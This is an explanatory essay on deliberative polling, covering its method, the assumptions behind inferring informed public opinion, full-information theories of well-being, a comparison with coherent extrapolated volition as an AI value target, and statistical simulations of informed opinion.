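# Deliberative polling as a model of what people would think on reflection

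## How a deliberative poll works and what it claims to show

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of the public before and after the participants read balanced briefings, discuss the issue in moderated small groups and question competing experts. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, proposed the idea in the *Atlantic Monthly* in August 1988, according to *Deliberative Polling®* (2009), an entry in Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation methods. The first event, on crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. Stanford University counts over 150 events in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions in *What is Deliberative Polling®?*. Fishkin holds the trademark and has directed or advised them all. Public bodies have used the results in decisions about electricity supply in Texas, segregated schools in Bulgaria and constitutional amendments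 in Mongolia, as Fishkin recounts in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (2019).

Advocates of deliberative polling claim that the answers a few hundred participants give at the end of a weekend estimate informed public opinion, meaning the distribution of views the whole public would hold if it knew more and had thought more about the issues. This claim also interests people who work on AI, who have reason to ask what a population would want after reflection.

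### The problem with ordinary polls

Fishkin began with presidential nominations. American parties had left the choice of candidate to primaries, and candidates campaigned in them through television spots and sound bites. His proposal, as Time described it in *Public Opinion* shortly before his 1991 book came out, was to fly a random sample of the whole electorate to one place, let them meet the candidates and debate the issues, and only then ask whom they preferred. He also wanted to address a defect he saw in polling generally. On many issues, he wrote, about four in five citizens have no stable opinion for a pollster to measure.

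In *Nation in a Room*, Fishkin traces much of this to what the political economist Anthony Downs called rational ignorance in the 1950s. Studying a complicated policy question takes hours of effort and produces one better-informed opinion among millions, which will almost certainly change nothing, so staying uninformed is a sensible use of time. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) apply the same reasoning to discussion, arguing that people with no incentive to gather facts about an issue have no incentive to weigh the arguments either.

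Pollsters get answers anyway, because respondents dislike saying they don't know. When George Bishop of the University of Cincinnati asked Americans about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, they offered opinions on it, although no such act existed. Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same questions between 1956 and 1960 and found that some answers varied almost at random. He called these non-attitudes. People who do hold real opinions have often discussed them only with friends who agree.

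Better sampling cannot fix the problem of top-of-the-head answers, because even a perfect sample would only count them accurately. Fishkin's remedy was to change the situation in which people answer. Each participant is one of a few hundred people in the poll and one of a dozen or so in a discussion group, which gives them a reason to prepare that a single voter among millions lacks.

### One poll from start to finish

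America in One Room, held in Dallas in September 2019, followed the full design. Fishkin and colleagues wanted to know how registered voters would judge 47 policy proposals that presidential candidates or other policy makers were discussing at the time. The proposals covered immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy.

Organizers first prepared briefing materials with the strongest evidence-based case for and against each proposal, and subject experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan advisory committee checked them for balance and accuracy. This can take many drafts. Fishkin recalls 19 for a 1999 poll on whether Australia should become a republic, where the advisory committee included the official campaigns for and against. Organizers also base the questionnaire largely on the briefing, according to *The Kaposvár Deliberative Poll* (Fishkin, Lengyel and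 colleagues, 2022), an account of an event about unemployment in Hungary. Whoever settles the briefing therefore largely decides which questions participants answer.

NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, then ran the first survey. It recruited registered voters from its standing national panel and asked them to rate every proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor) before they had seen any of the materials. Organizers normally interview people before inviting them so that they can compare the answers of those who come with the answers of those who stay at home.

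The random sample shrinks because many of the people interviewed do not attend. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell report in *Considered Opinions* that 869 people gave interviews for the Manchester poll and 301 turned up, despite a £50 payment, a free weekend in a good hotel and many phone calls. In Kaposvár, 1,514 people gave interviews and 108 turned up. On 50 of 67 attitude questions, those who came to Kaposvár did not differ significantly from those who stayed away. Fishkin and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were broadly representative and describe the remaining differences as generally small. Still, 17 significant differences is well above the three or so expected by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold.

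In Dallas, 526 people arrived on a Thursday afternoon and left after lunch on Sunday. They stayed in the same groups of about 13 throughout, alternating between small-group and plenary sessions of 90 minutes each. Organizers assign people to groups at random, so participants meet people they would seldom talk politics with at home. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, say moderators must keep the talk civil, draw out the shy, hold back the talkative, and see that the group airs every major argument in the briefing. Moderators must also give no hint of their own position. Each group then agrees on questions for a panel of experts or politicians who disagree with one another. Most of these questions concern costs, consequences and trade-offs, on which informed people differ, so a lopsided panel could seriously distort the discussion.

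Just before leaving, participants filled in the first questionnaire again, along with some questions about the event. Another 844 registered voters, the control group, answered essentially the same questions over roughly the same period. Researchers use a control group, made up of comparable people who do not take part, to detect changes that would have happened anyway, for instance because of the news. Not every deliberative poll has had one. The Manchester poll had no randomly assigned control group, so Luskin and colleagues call it a quasi-experiment. In several later polls, researchers interviewed a separate random sample by telephone at about the time of the closing questionnaire. That comes close to random assignment, except that the control sample includes people who would have declined to attend the weekend.

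A comparison of this kind measures the combined effect of everything participants experience, starting with the invitation. In the weeks before the event, many read more news and argue with their families, knowing that they may appear on television. During the event, they keep talking in corridors and bars. Elite influence, meaning opinion change caused by the positions or framing of politicians, experts, sponsors or organizers, could occur at nearly every stage. The advisory committee, neutral moderators and panelists with opposing views are there largely to prevent it.

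### Private answers and no group verdict

Participants answer the final questionnaire confidentially, and nobody asks the groups to agree on anything. After three days with the same dozen people, a participant who had to raise a hand might go along with the group, but a confidential questionnaire lets her disagree without the others knowing.

Other methods do ask for a joint result. Citizens' juries, with up to two dozen members, try to reach consensus on a recommendation, and the citizens' assembly in British Columbia, with about 160 members, met over successive weekends to arrive at one. A joint text can hide how many members signed it reluctantly, whereas a deliberative poll yields several hundred separate sets of answers, in which any convergence will be visible. *Deliberative Distortions?*, a paper on how group discussion can go wrong, notes that having to make a collective decision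 may alter the discussion's effects. Confidentiality protects what a person writes on the form, but it cannot undo any influence the group had on her opinion in the days before.

### What the poll measures and what its organizers infer

Luskin and colleagues write that an ordinary poll shows what the public thinks, while a deliberative poll shows what it would think "if it thought more earnestly and had more information". They promise only "some glimpse" of this hypothetical public. Stanford University makes a stronger claim, that the changes in opinion represent the conclusions the public would reach if it had the opportunity to become more informed and engaged. Fishkin's 1995 book, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews (1995), refers to the public that people would become if everyone had a comparable chance to "behave more like ideal citizens". These claims differ in strength, and evidence that supports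 the first may not be enough to support the others.

In Dallas, the organizers measured the ratings that 523 people wrote down at the end of a long weekend (three of the 526 participants dropped out). From these ratings they infer that the rest of the country's registered voters would have given similar ones had they considered the proposals under similar conditions. Fishkin calls this a "hypothetical inference" and regards it as both the merit and the vulnerability of the method. He writes that it depends on a representative sample and on conditions that observers can accept as good ones. An election forecast can be checked against the result, but the whole public never takes part in a deliberative weekend, so researchers have to test this inference indirectly.

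An information effect is the estimated difference between the opinions people express and those they would express with more knowledge. Some researchers estimate it from ordinary surveys by comparing better-informed respondents with otherwise similar worse-informed ones. A deliberative poll is more direct because it raises the knowledge of the same people and records their answers again. But the participants also think harder and become more involved, so the shift between the two questionnaires is not a pure information effect. Luskin and colleagues distinguish the gains in information, thought and involvement but analyze only information, partly because it is the easiest to measure.

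### Individual change and net change

Suppose 100 participants are asked whether a reservoir should be built. Before the weekend, 50 say yes and 50 say no. By the end, 20 have switched from yes to no and 20 from no to yes. Individual change is large, because 40 of the 100 changed their answer. Net change, the shift in the group's average or percentage, is zero, since the number saying yes is still 50. If 20 had switched to yes and only 8 to no, fewer people would have changed their answer, but the net change would have been 12 percentage points.

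The claim about the public concerns the group figure. If that figure doesn't change after deliberation, an ordinary poll would already have given the right number for informed opinion, even if two in five respondents would have revised their answers on reflection. Some political scientists think this is roughly how things work, because uninformed people's mistakes cancel out across a large population. Others go further and argue that individuals use shortcuts to reach the opinions they would hold if well informed, in which case few people should change their answers. Luskin and colleagues reject both positions, and a reliable net change would be evidence against both.

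Switching by itself is weaker evidence because, as Fishkin and Luskin grant, some of it could be random change in half-formed attitudes. A control group helps show how much. If 30 of 100 people in the control group also gave a different answer the second time, with no briefing and no discussion, much of the movement in the reservoir example is probably ordinary inconsistency.

Some researchers survey the participants again later. Retention is the share of the change measured at the end of the event that remains in the later survey. If support rises from 50 to 62 percent over the weekend and is 59 percent a year later, 9 of the 12 points remain, so retention is 75 percent. Retention means little when the original change was close to zero. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues used such a follow-up in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, about a year after America in One Room.

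### Reflection as a target for AI

Idealized reflection is a hypothetical process in which people correct their views under better conditions, such as more knowledge, time and argument. For example, a resident votes to close a clinic because she believes that nobody uses it, but she would vote to keep it open if she saw the attendance figures. The second vote seems closer to what she really wants. Some philosophers generalize this and hold that what is good for a person depends on what she would want after full reflection. Nobody carries out the process, so its result depends on which facts the philosopher stipulates that people learn, how long they have, and whom they argue with.

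Designers of AI systems need a value target, a specification of what a system should aim for or treat as good. People's present preferences are the obvious candidate, but they have the defects that Fishkin found in polls. Some rest on factual mistakes, and others formed only when someone asked the question. A powerful system that acted on these preferences would act on the mistakes too. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed that an AI should instead act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. He left it to the AI to work out what that is, and people have no independent way to observe the answer.

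A deliberative poll provides some of the same conditions on a small scale, and people can observe it. Fishkin and Luskin, writing about political philosophy rather than AI, argued in 2005 that the behavior of real participants can replace the controversial stipulations a thought experiment needs about how people would reason. After more than 150 events, researchers can also study how far opinions usually move, whether the movement lasts and what happens when organizers change the procedure, which they could not do with a purely imagined process. The number of events shows that ordinary people will come and deliberate, but it is much weaker evidence that the rest of the public would have reached the same views. The conditions are also far more modest than Yudkowsky's, since participants in Dallas had one long weekend for 47 proposals.

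## What the claim about an informed public assumes

Suppose 62 percent of the participants in a deliberative poll favor a proposal on the last afternoon. To conclude that about 62 percent of an informed public would favor it, the organizers need five premises:

1. The participants represent the public both in the views they start with and in how they respond to information and argument.
2. The event supplies the relevant information and arguments fairly.
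3. That information and those arguments cause the changes in opinion.
4. Another fair briefing, or another grouping of the same people, would give much the same result.
5. There is one settled answer to find.

Organizers can compare the participants' starting views with those of the people who stayed at home, but they cannot check how the people at home would have responded to the event. Suppose half the public and half the participants support a reservoir at the outset, but people who give up a weekend for politics are unusually open to argument. After hearing about the flooding, 20 of every 50 supporters at the event turn against the reservoir and nobody moves the other way, which leaves support at 30 percent. If only 5 of every 50 supporters at home would have done the same, informed support among them would be 45 percent, and comparing starting views would not have revealed the difference.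 Fishkin and Luskin found that social and demographic traits hardly predict who changes or in which direction, so a shortage of, say, young men should not matter much, though differences in temperament could still matter.

Fairness, as Fishkin and Luskin define it, depends on the debate a country is already having. They ask that arguments be answered with counterarguments and that every point of view held by a significant part of the population get attention. The briefing covers proposals prominent among politicians and experts. A sound argument that hardly anyone yet makes would probably be left out.

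To support the premise that the arguments changed participants' opinions, a study must rule out more than the week's news. Participants might have followed a likeable moderator or the most confident person at the table. A control group cannot separate these influences from the arguments, because its members were exposed to neither.

With these three premises, organizers could say how this particular event would affect the whole public. Stanford University's claim about the conclusions the public would reach also needs the other two premises, which are separate from each other. For example, every fair version of the weekend might lead to the same figure, yet participants might keep changing their minds for a year afterwards.

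### Two hypothetical publics

Fishkin and Luskin want to know what would happen if the whole public received the same treatment as the sample. That could mean either that each person becomes informed while politics stays as it is, or that everyone deliberates at once and parties and the media respond.

Suppose a city government proposes a daily charge for driving into the center, and 40 percent of people support it in an ordinary poll. Participants in a deliberative poll learn that the charge would shorten journeys considerably, and that residents of the eastern suburbs, which have no train, would pay the most. After weighing these effects, 55 percent of participants support the charge. That may be a good estimate of how much support there would be if the whole city learned the same things, provided the politics around the charge stayed the same.

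Now suppose the whole city deliberates. The opposition party, which had campaigned against any charge, keeps hearing the same complaint about the eastern suburbs and proposes a charge that exempts them. Support for the original plan falls to 30 percent because people now have a better plan to compare it with. They know the same facts as before and reason just as well. If the opposition had instead made resistance to the charge a test of party loyalty, support might have ended up at 45 percent. Neither result would mean that the poll had measured the first counterfactual badly.

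The difference could matter a great deal in elections. Fishkin and Luskin report that in a deliberative poll just before Britain's 1997 general election, the Liberal Democrats gained about 20 percent of the sample's votes while the Conservatives and Labour each lost about 10 percent. The participants were judging the parties as they stood. If the whole electorate had moved like this a month earlier, the two larger parties would presumably have attacked the Liberal Democrats' policies or copied them. Voters who had thought a Liberal Democrat vote would be wasted in their constituency would also have had reason to reconsider.

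A public that took up an issue through its usual newspapers and friends might not learn the same things as participants in a deliberative poll. Before Denmark's 2000 referendum on the euro, researchers tested participants an additional time, when they arrived at the event. In the preceding weeks, supporters and opponents of the euro had each mostly learned facts that suited their own side. At the event, each group learned more of the facts that suited the other side. This is only one poll, but it gives some reason to doubt that more discussion across a whole country would resemble a larger version of the event.

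A poll of a few hundred people can estimate only the first counterfactual, which is enough for some purposes. Fishkin and Luskin say the results have "recommending force" and offer policy-makers and citizens better cues than ordinary polls do. A mayor who must decide on the charge next month, given the parties' current positions, can use such a cue. Someone who wants to know what a more thoughtful democracy would choose needs the second counterfactual.

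### Full-information theories of a person's good

Even with politics fixed, one can ask why the answer a person would give after a briefing should count for more than her answer today. Philosophers who tie a person's good to what she would want on reflection face a version of this question. Their most influential accounts are full-information theories, which take reflection to mean being fully informed about one's options. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who proposed comparing two things by asking which one a person prefers once she is fully acquainted with both. Even Loeb (1995), a critic, grants in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that tying a person's good to her own motivations is undeniably attractive.

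Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure that he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, a person draws on the accepted science of her day, other publicly accessible evidence and the principles of logic. She then vividly and repeatedly brings to mind everything from these sources that could affect her desires. Brandt defines something as good if she would desire it after doing this.

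In Peter Railton's 1986 version, a person's good consists in what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. Railton appeals to what the informed self would advise, rather than what she would want for herself, because the two can differ. A fully informed traveler has no use for a guidebook, but she would want her actual, badly informed self to carry one.

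David Enoch objected in 2005 that philosophers who think desires make things good have no reason to improve the desires first. Sobel reports that Enoch drew a comparison with a watch. People charge a watch's battery because the correct time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would not matter. Sobel replies that the information is meant to give the person an accurate idea of what an option would be like, which is an ordinary fact and not a fact about what is good. A desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the option as it really is. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order of the flavors, without assuming that any flavor is the right answer.

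This reply applies fairly well to deliberative polls. Organizers can see that a participant who is wrong about the number of immigrants by a factor of ten is not judging the immigration policy as it is, even if they don't know which policy is right. But the careful tester also varies the order of the flavors, while participants in a typical deliberative poll all read the same briefing.

### Whether one person could take it all in

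In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) called the full-information approach unworkable. When he defended idealization against Enoch in 2009, he still thought that this objection was serious and that informed-desire accounts were the most plausible available.

The objection concerns how the informed self would learn what each possible life is like. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of Sobel's argument, distinguishes the ways she might do so. If she only reads reports, she misses whatever people can learn only by experience. If she lives the lives in turn and remembers them, her memories change the later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who remembers many of her possible first kisses cannot experience the next as a person who has never kissed anyone. If she forgets each life before starting another, she makes a series of judgments from different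 points of view and needs some way to combine them when they conflict. Sobel says that Velleman, Loeb and Connie Rosati shared his doubt that anyone could have an accurate forecast of every option.

Rosati also doubted that the informed self would have any authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, she imagines a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. The woman's fully informed self would need empathy to understand how this hurts them. If the woman herself lacks empathy, she may have no more reason to follow that self's advice than a chocolate-hater has to order what an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would choose. Rosati also argues that an informed self able to appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one would need to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base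 a preference.

Another difficulty is that Brandt's instructions do not specify the order in which people learn things. Suppose one person reads about a nuclear accident and then about fifty years of safe operation, and another reads the same two reports in the reverse order. They end up with the same facts, but the first may read the safety record with the accident in mind and stay more frightened. In that case, the question of what someone would want with full information has at least two answers.

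One reply is to require less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories on which the person knows everything there is to know about her options. Rosati herself might accept a theory that required only what the person is capable of knowing. Deliberative polls set a similarly modest requirement, since a participant can learn what a tariff costs without becoming a different person. The objection has more force on questions such as assisted dying, where a person needs to know what it is like to be very ill. Hearing from a group member who has nursed a dying parent helps, but it does not give the other participants that experience.

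Another reply is to accept that some comparisons have no exact answer. Gwern thinks it is a mistake to demand a procedure that never errs, since almost any moral theory would fail that test. One reader's reply to *Against utilitarianism* compares a person's good to baldness, a concept that is meaningful even though it has unclear cases. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some another, perhaps neither life is better for her. But another reader points out that a day with a good book is plainly better than a day of beatings by angry baboons. On this view, there could be a settled informed opinion on some proposals in a deliberative poll and none on others.

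*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* contains a more elaborate proposal, which is to simulate many versions of a person, developed from different starting times along different paths, and let them vote and trade. A deliberative poll does something loosely similar with real people. In Dallas there were about 40 discussion groups, and each presumably took up the arguments in its own way. If the effects of order vary randomly between groups, they will tend to cancel out in the average, so the overall result can be stable even though each participant's answer depends partly on chance. This seems the best reply to the problem of order, but influences that all the groups share, such as the briefing, the panel and the wording of the questions, do not cancel out however many groups there are.

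Rosati's point about authority is harder to answer. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her, so a woman who lacks empathy but wishes she were kinder has a reason to heed her fully informed judgment. This reply doesn't cover a woman who has no such wish. Deliberative polls raise a similar problem, because people who did not take part may not have a reason to accept the participants' conclusions. Fishkin and Luskin compare the recommending force of their results with that of John Rawls's original position, an imagined choice of principles by people who do not know their own place in society. Murphy (1999) notes that critics asked why the decisions of Rawls's imaginary contractors should bind real people, and that full-information theories face the same question. The participants in a deliberative poll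 are at least real, and they can explain to a neighbor why they changed their minds, though the neighbor may remain unconvinced.

### The conditions of coherent extrapolated volition

CEV asks for much more than information. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, defines it as what humanity would wish under four conditions, which he illustrates mainly with a man called Fred:

- If we "knew more". Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so box B is what he wants in the relevant sense.
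- If we "thought faster". Yudkowsky includes thinking smarter as well as having more time to think.
- If we "were more the people we wished we were". Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he also hopes to outgrow hatred and would later be horrified at the killing. Yudkowsky would not count the desire to kill as part of what Fred wants.
- If we "had grown up farther together". The AI has to predict how people would influence one another, and not just what each would decide alone.

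Yudkowsky then restricts which results count. The AI should act where the predictions converge and people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere", and leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable. The last two conditions require the procedure to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". Fred's volition therefore includes only the desires he would want it to include, and the procedure can rewrite or replace itself if people would want that. Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, strengthens the first two conditions so that people would know everything the AI knows and consider all the arguments as fast as the AI can. It also adds perfect self-knowledge and better self-control.

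| | CEV | Weekend deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Everything the AI knows, in Arbital's version | A briefing, the panel's answers and what other participants say |
| Time | As much growth and reflection as the AI can usefully predict | Some weeks of preparation and about three days together |
| Reasoning ability | Faster and better than any human's | The participants' own, with a moderator to keep the discussion balanced |
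| Change of character | People become more like the people they wish they were | Not part of the design |
| Social interaction | Humanity grows up together, in a prediction | About a dozen strangers talk in person while society stays as it is |
| Aggregation | Strong, clear wishes count for more, and the AI acts only where wishes cohere | Each participant's answer goes into an average or percentage for every question |

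The two differ most in the rows on character and aggregation. Yudkowsky says that a weak, confused preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent. A deliberative poll that reported only percentages would favor the 60 percent. Average ratings capture a little of this difference in strength. If 60 of 100 participants rate a proposal 6 out of 10, another 30 rate it 5 and the remaining 10 rate it 0, the average is 5.1, barely above the midpoint. In the same essay, though, Yudkowsky revises his rules about coherence and says he is still working these issues out.

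Yudkowsky also measures the distance between a predicted wish and the person as she is now. The distance is short if she would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it to her, and long if she would find it incomprehensible. A weekend poll stays close to the short end, which may be an advantage. Yudkowsky thinks that people who help a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily accept, and that if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision should stand. He makes an exception for a superintelligent AI, whose powers he thinks call for different precautions.

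CEV also depends on something like the last two premises about deliberative polls. Yudkowsky allows that different reasonable definitions of the starting procedure may lead to different final answers or to the same one. He wants the AI to stop safely if humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to predict. According to Arbital, an AI should leave people alone where their wishes do not cohere, as with pizza toppings. If their wishes did not cohere at all, the programmers would have chosen a bad definition. Arbital also warns against trying a dozen definitions of CEV until one passes, because that one would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. A poll organizer who kept rewriting a briefing until the results looked sensible would run much the same risk.

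### If the setting constructs the opinion

The claim assumes that the public has an informed opinion for a deliberative poll to find. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that the context of a decision shapes people's preferences and that a collective will does not exist independently of the procedure used to represent it. They also point out that participants still choose among options that someone else set, although most policy problems are open-ended. A critic could go further and say that the weekend of deliberation creates an informed opinion where there was none.

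Fishkin could accept much of this, because he began from the finding that many people have no real opinion to measure. There can be a fact about what someone would conclude before she has concluded it. A person who has never multiplied 17 by 24 has no belief about the answer, but she will get 408 if she works it out correctly. Every correct method of multiplying gives 408, but two equally fair methods of forming an opinion on policy might give different answers. The fact that the setting constructs the opinion is a serious problem only if the answers differ.

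An informed public's majority view can depend on which questions it is asked. Suppose a third of a city's informed residents rank a tram first, more buses second and a new road third. Another third rank buses first, the road second and the tram third, and the rest rank the road first, the tram second and buses third. Two thirds then prefer the tram to buses, two thirds prefer buses to the road, and two thirds prefer the road to the tram. Each resident's preferences are consistent, but the majority's choice depends on which pair of options the questionnaire contains. Fishkin and Luskin report that deliberation makes such cycles less likely, at least on issues that are not already prominent, because more participants come to rank the options along a common scale, such as cheap to expensive. That helps when the list of options is fixed, but organizers still have to decide what goes on it.

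Individuals can also have circular preferences. In an example from Arbital, someone prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One could ask what she would want after learning that her preferences are circular. If her answer varied wildly with the explanation, one could let her choose from all three at once, or just make sure the pizza isn't poisoned, since she clearly doesn't want poison however the question is put. So preferences aren't all arbitrary just because a setting constructs some of them.

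Fishkin and Luskin prefer real events to thought experiments partly because seemingly trivial differences in how a philosopher describes an imagined choice can lead to very different principles. But a real event has a particular briefing, set of moderators and list of options. Running it shows how people respond to those conditions but doesn't determine which of several equally fair sets of conditions to use. In 2005 they said they had only begun to investigate the effects of the moderators and the briefing, and asked what would happen if participants read partisan magazines instead of the briefing.

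Organizers could test whether the choice of briefing affects the result by giving half the groups one fair briefing on the reservoir and the other half a different one. If support were 58 percent in one half and 60 percent in the other, it would hardly matter that the event had constructed the opinions. If support were 40 percent in one half and 60 percent in the other, and the samples were large enough to rule out chance, organizers could honestly report only a range, not either figure alone, as what the informed public thinks.

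## Statistical estimates of informed opinion

Researchers can also estimate informed public opinion from an ordinary survey that measures political knowledge, without briefing people or bringing them together for a weekend of moderated discussion. They use the answers of knowledgeable respondents to estimate how everyone else would answer if they knew as much. This simulated informed opinion provides an outside check on deliberative polls because nobody chooses the arguments or speakers, but the method has serious problems of its own.

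### The calculation

The simulation compares well-informed people with less informed people who resemble them, and keeps every social group at its actual size. Reporting only what the best-informed respondents think would not be enough, because they tend to be richer and better educated than the rest of the public, and their opinions partly reflect those circumstances.

Let *k* be a respondent's knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *x* be a demographic trait, such as 1 for renters and 0 for homeowners. The researcher fits this equation to the survey:

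P(yes) = F(a + b·k + c·x + d·k·x)

P(yes) is the probability that a respondent supports the proposal, and F is a function that keeps this probability between 0 and 1. The coefficient *b* measures how support changes with knowledge among homeowners, and *c* measures how renters' support differs from homeowners' when neither group knows anything. The interaction coefficient, *d*, allows knowledge to affect the two groups' support by different amounts or in opposite directions. A typical model includes about twenty traits, such as age, income, education, race, sex, union membership, region and religion, each with its own *c* and *d*.

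The researcher then sets *k* to 1 for all N respondents, leaves their other traits alone, and averages the predictions:

Informed support = (1/N) · Σ F(a + b + c·xᵢ + d·xᵢ)

The estimated information effect is this figure minus the support in the original survey.

Suppose a city considers allowing apartment blocks on streets of detached houses, and assume for simplicity that support changes linearly with knowledge. Among homeowners, support falls from 50 percent at zero knowledge to 30 percent at full knowledge, because informed homeowners see that parking could become harder. Among renters, it rises from 40 percent to 80 percent, because informed renters expect lower rents.

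| | Share of city | Average knowledge | Support in survey | Support at full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 60% | 0.75 | 35% | 30% |
| Renters | 40% | 0.25 | 50% | 80% |
| Whole city | 100% | 0.55 | 41% | 50% |

The information effect is 9 percentage points. The average resident would move by 15 points, but homeowners would move by 5 and renters by 30 in the opposite direction, so some of the movement cancels out. If nine in ten of the best-informed residents are homeowners, surveying only the best-informed would have given 35 percent, which is further from the simulated figure than the original survey result was.

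The renters' 80 percent is the least certain number in the table. If hardly any renters in the survey score near 1, the researcher has to assume that the trend among renters with low and middle scores continues up to 1. A large sample of renters does not help much if nearly all of them know little.

### Votes and policy opinions

Larry Bartels used the method in *Uninformed votes* (1996) to test whether voters' ignorance is harmless, either because they rely on shortcuts such as party labels or because their individual mistakes cancel out. He analyzed surveys from the six American presidential elections between 1972 and 1992, and measured knowledge by the interviewer's impression of how well informed each respondent was.

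Bartels rejected both ideas. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a given candidate differed by about 10 percentage points from what it would have been with full information. Much of this difference canceled out across voters, but incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better, and Democratic candidates almost 2 points better, than they would have with a fully informed electorate. Bartels had suggested that people who know little are reluctant to back an unfamiliar candidate, which would explain the incumbents' advantage.

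Bartels later wrote in *The Irrational Electorate*, published in The Wilson Quarterly, that actual votes fell about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips. So a voter with a 70 percent chance of voting Republican if fully informed might have had a 60 percent chance in practice. He contrasted this with work by Richard Lau and David Redlawsk, who took voters' partisanship, policy positions and judgments of the candidates as given, even where these might have rested on errors. By that easier standard, about 70 percent of voters chose the candidate who best matched their preferences.

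The aggregate effect on votes may be smaller than Bartels thought. When the simulation also allows knowledge to affect whether people vote, more knowledge mainly raises turnout and strengthens people's existing leanings. Some people change their vote, but these changes largely cancel out.

People have fewer shortcuts for answering policy questions than for choosing between two parties. In a 1998 article, Scott Althaus applied the method to more than forty policy questions, using the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies and measuring knowledge with factual questions. He found significant distortions in both ideological directions. Fully informed opinion was more liberal than surveyed opinion on social questions such as abortion, but more conservative on the size of government. On foreign policy, it was more favorable to involvement abroad and slightly less favorable to military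 force.

Althaus attributed the distortions both to the public's modest average knowledge and to its uneven spread across groups. Unequal knowledge can distort a poll even if no one is mistaken about policy. Suppose a sample contains 100 renters and 100 homeowners, and 40 of the renters but only 10 of the homeowners say they don't know. Published percentages based on the remaining answers then describe the opinions of 60 renters and 90 homeowners.

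Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter had used a similar simulation in their 1996 book *What Americans Know about Politics and Why It Matters*. They argued that more informed members of a group understand its interests better. On this view, the 80 percent support among the simulated renters in the example would be a better guide to what is good for renters than the 50 percent support in the survey.

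In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), Althaus likewise discussed interests as fully informed preferences. He quoted the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, whose account of such preferences includes the knowledge people would have if they could live out the consequences of each choice before making it. This is close to the full-information theories of a person's good, but the surveys measure far less. A respondent can get the top score by knowing which party controls the House of Representatives and where the candidates stand, so "fully informed" in the survey estimates means only a top score on a short quiz or an interviewer's rating scale.

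### Whether knowledge explains the difference

Two nurses might share the same age, income, religion and region. One grew up in a family that argued about politics at dinner, and still reads the news every morning. The other finds politics tedious. If they disagree about taxes, the simulation counts the disagreement as an effect of the first nurse's knowledge, although she may have kept her parents' views. She may also have picked up opinions, along with facts, from like-minded friends who follow politics.

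The main objection to the method is that the coefficients on knowledge also capture anything associated with knowledge that the survey did not record, including curiosity, temperament and social circle. Attentive people also hear more messages from politicians, as the political scientist John Zaller emphasized, so some of what looks like the effect of information may be elite influence. Althaus's results do little to answer this objection. They combine social liberalism with doubts about big government, a familiar outlook among educated, well-off people, and although his model adjusts for education and income, it cannot adjust for whom people talk to.

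Data from the five presidential elections between 1992 and 2008 give some reason to take the objection seriously. Researchers usually check whether adding knowledge and its interactions makes the model fit the votes better. But replacing knowledge with the number of adults in a respondent's household, which should have little to do with presidential votes, also improved the fit significantly in three of the five years, so a better fit is poor evidence that knowledge changes votes. In the same data, changing people's scores on authoritarian and egalitarian values produced predictions much like those from raising their knowledge. The margins of error overlapped in nine of twelve comparisons, though this does not prove the effects are equal.

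A defender of the simulation could argue that similar predictions should be expected if knowledge changes people's values. For example, someone who learns how poor families live might become more egalitarian. But basic values usually form before people know much about politics, and they affect which facts people accept. Researchers who interview a cross-section of the public only once cannot tell whether the knowledge or the values came first.

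Interviewing the same people more than once avoids part of the problem. In *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, Sekhon used surveys that did this during election campaigns. He matched voters who became better informed with voters who were similar at the start of the campaign but didn't become better informed, then compared their votes. In the United States, the two groups' voting intentions differed in September, but by November he could detect no significant difference. In Mexico's 2000 election, the difference persisted to election day.

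Sekhon's explanation is that in established democracies, parties, interest groups and polls give inattentive people enough cues to catch up with their neighbors by the time they vote. He measured political knowledge with interviewers' ratings, factual questions and questions about the campaign itself, and got substantially the same results with each. This makes it unlikely that Bartels found an effect only because he relied on interviewers' ratings. Matthew Levendusky also questioned the effects of political information in a 2011 article, which the blog post *What People Know isn't as Important as We Thought* (2011) describes as a challenge to the conventional wisdom.

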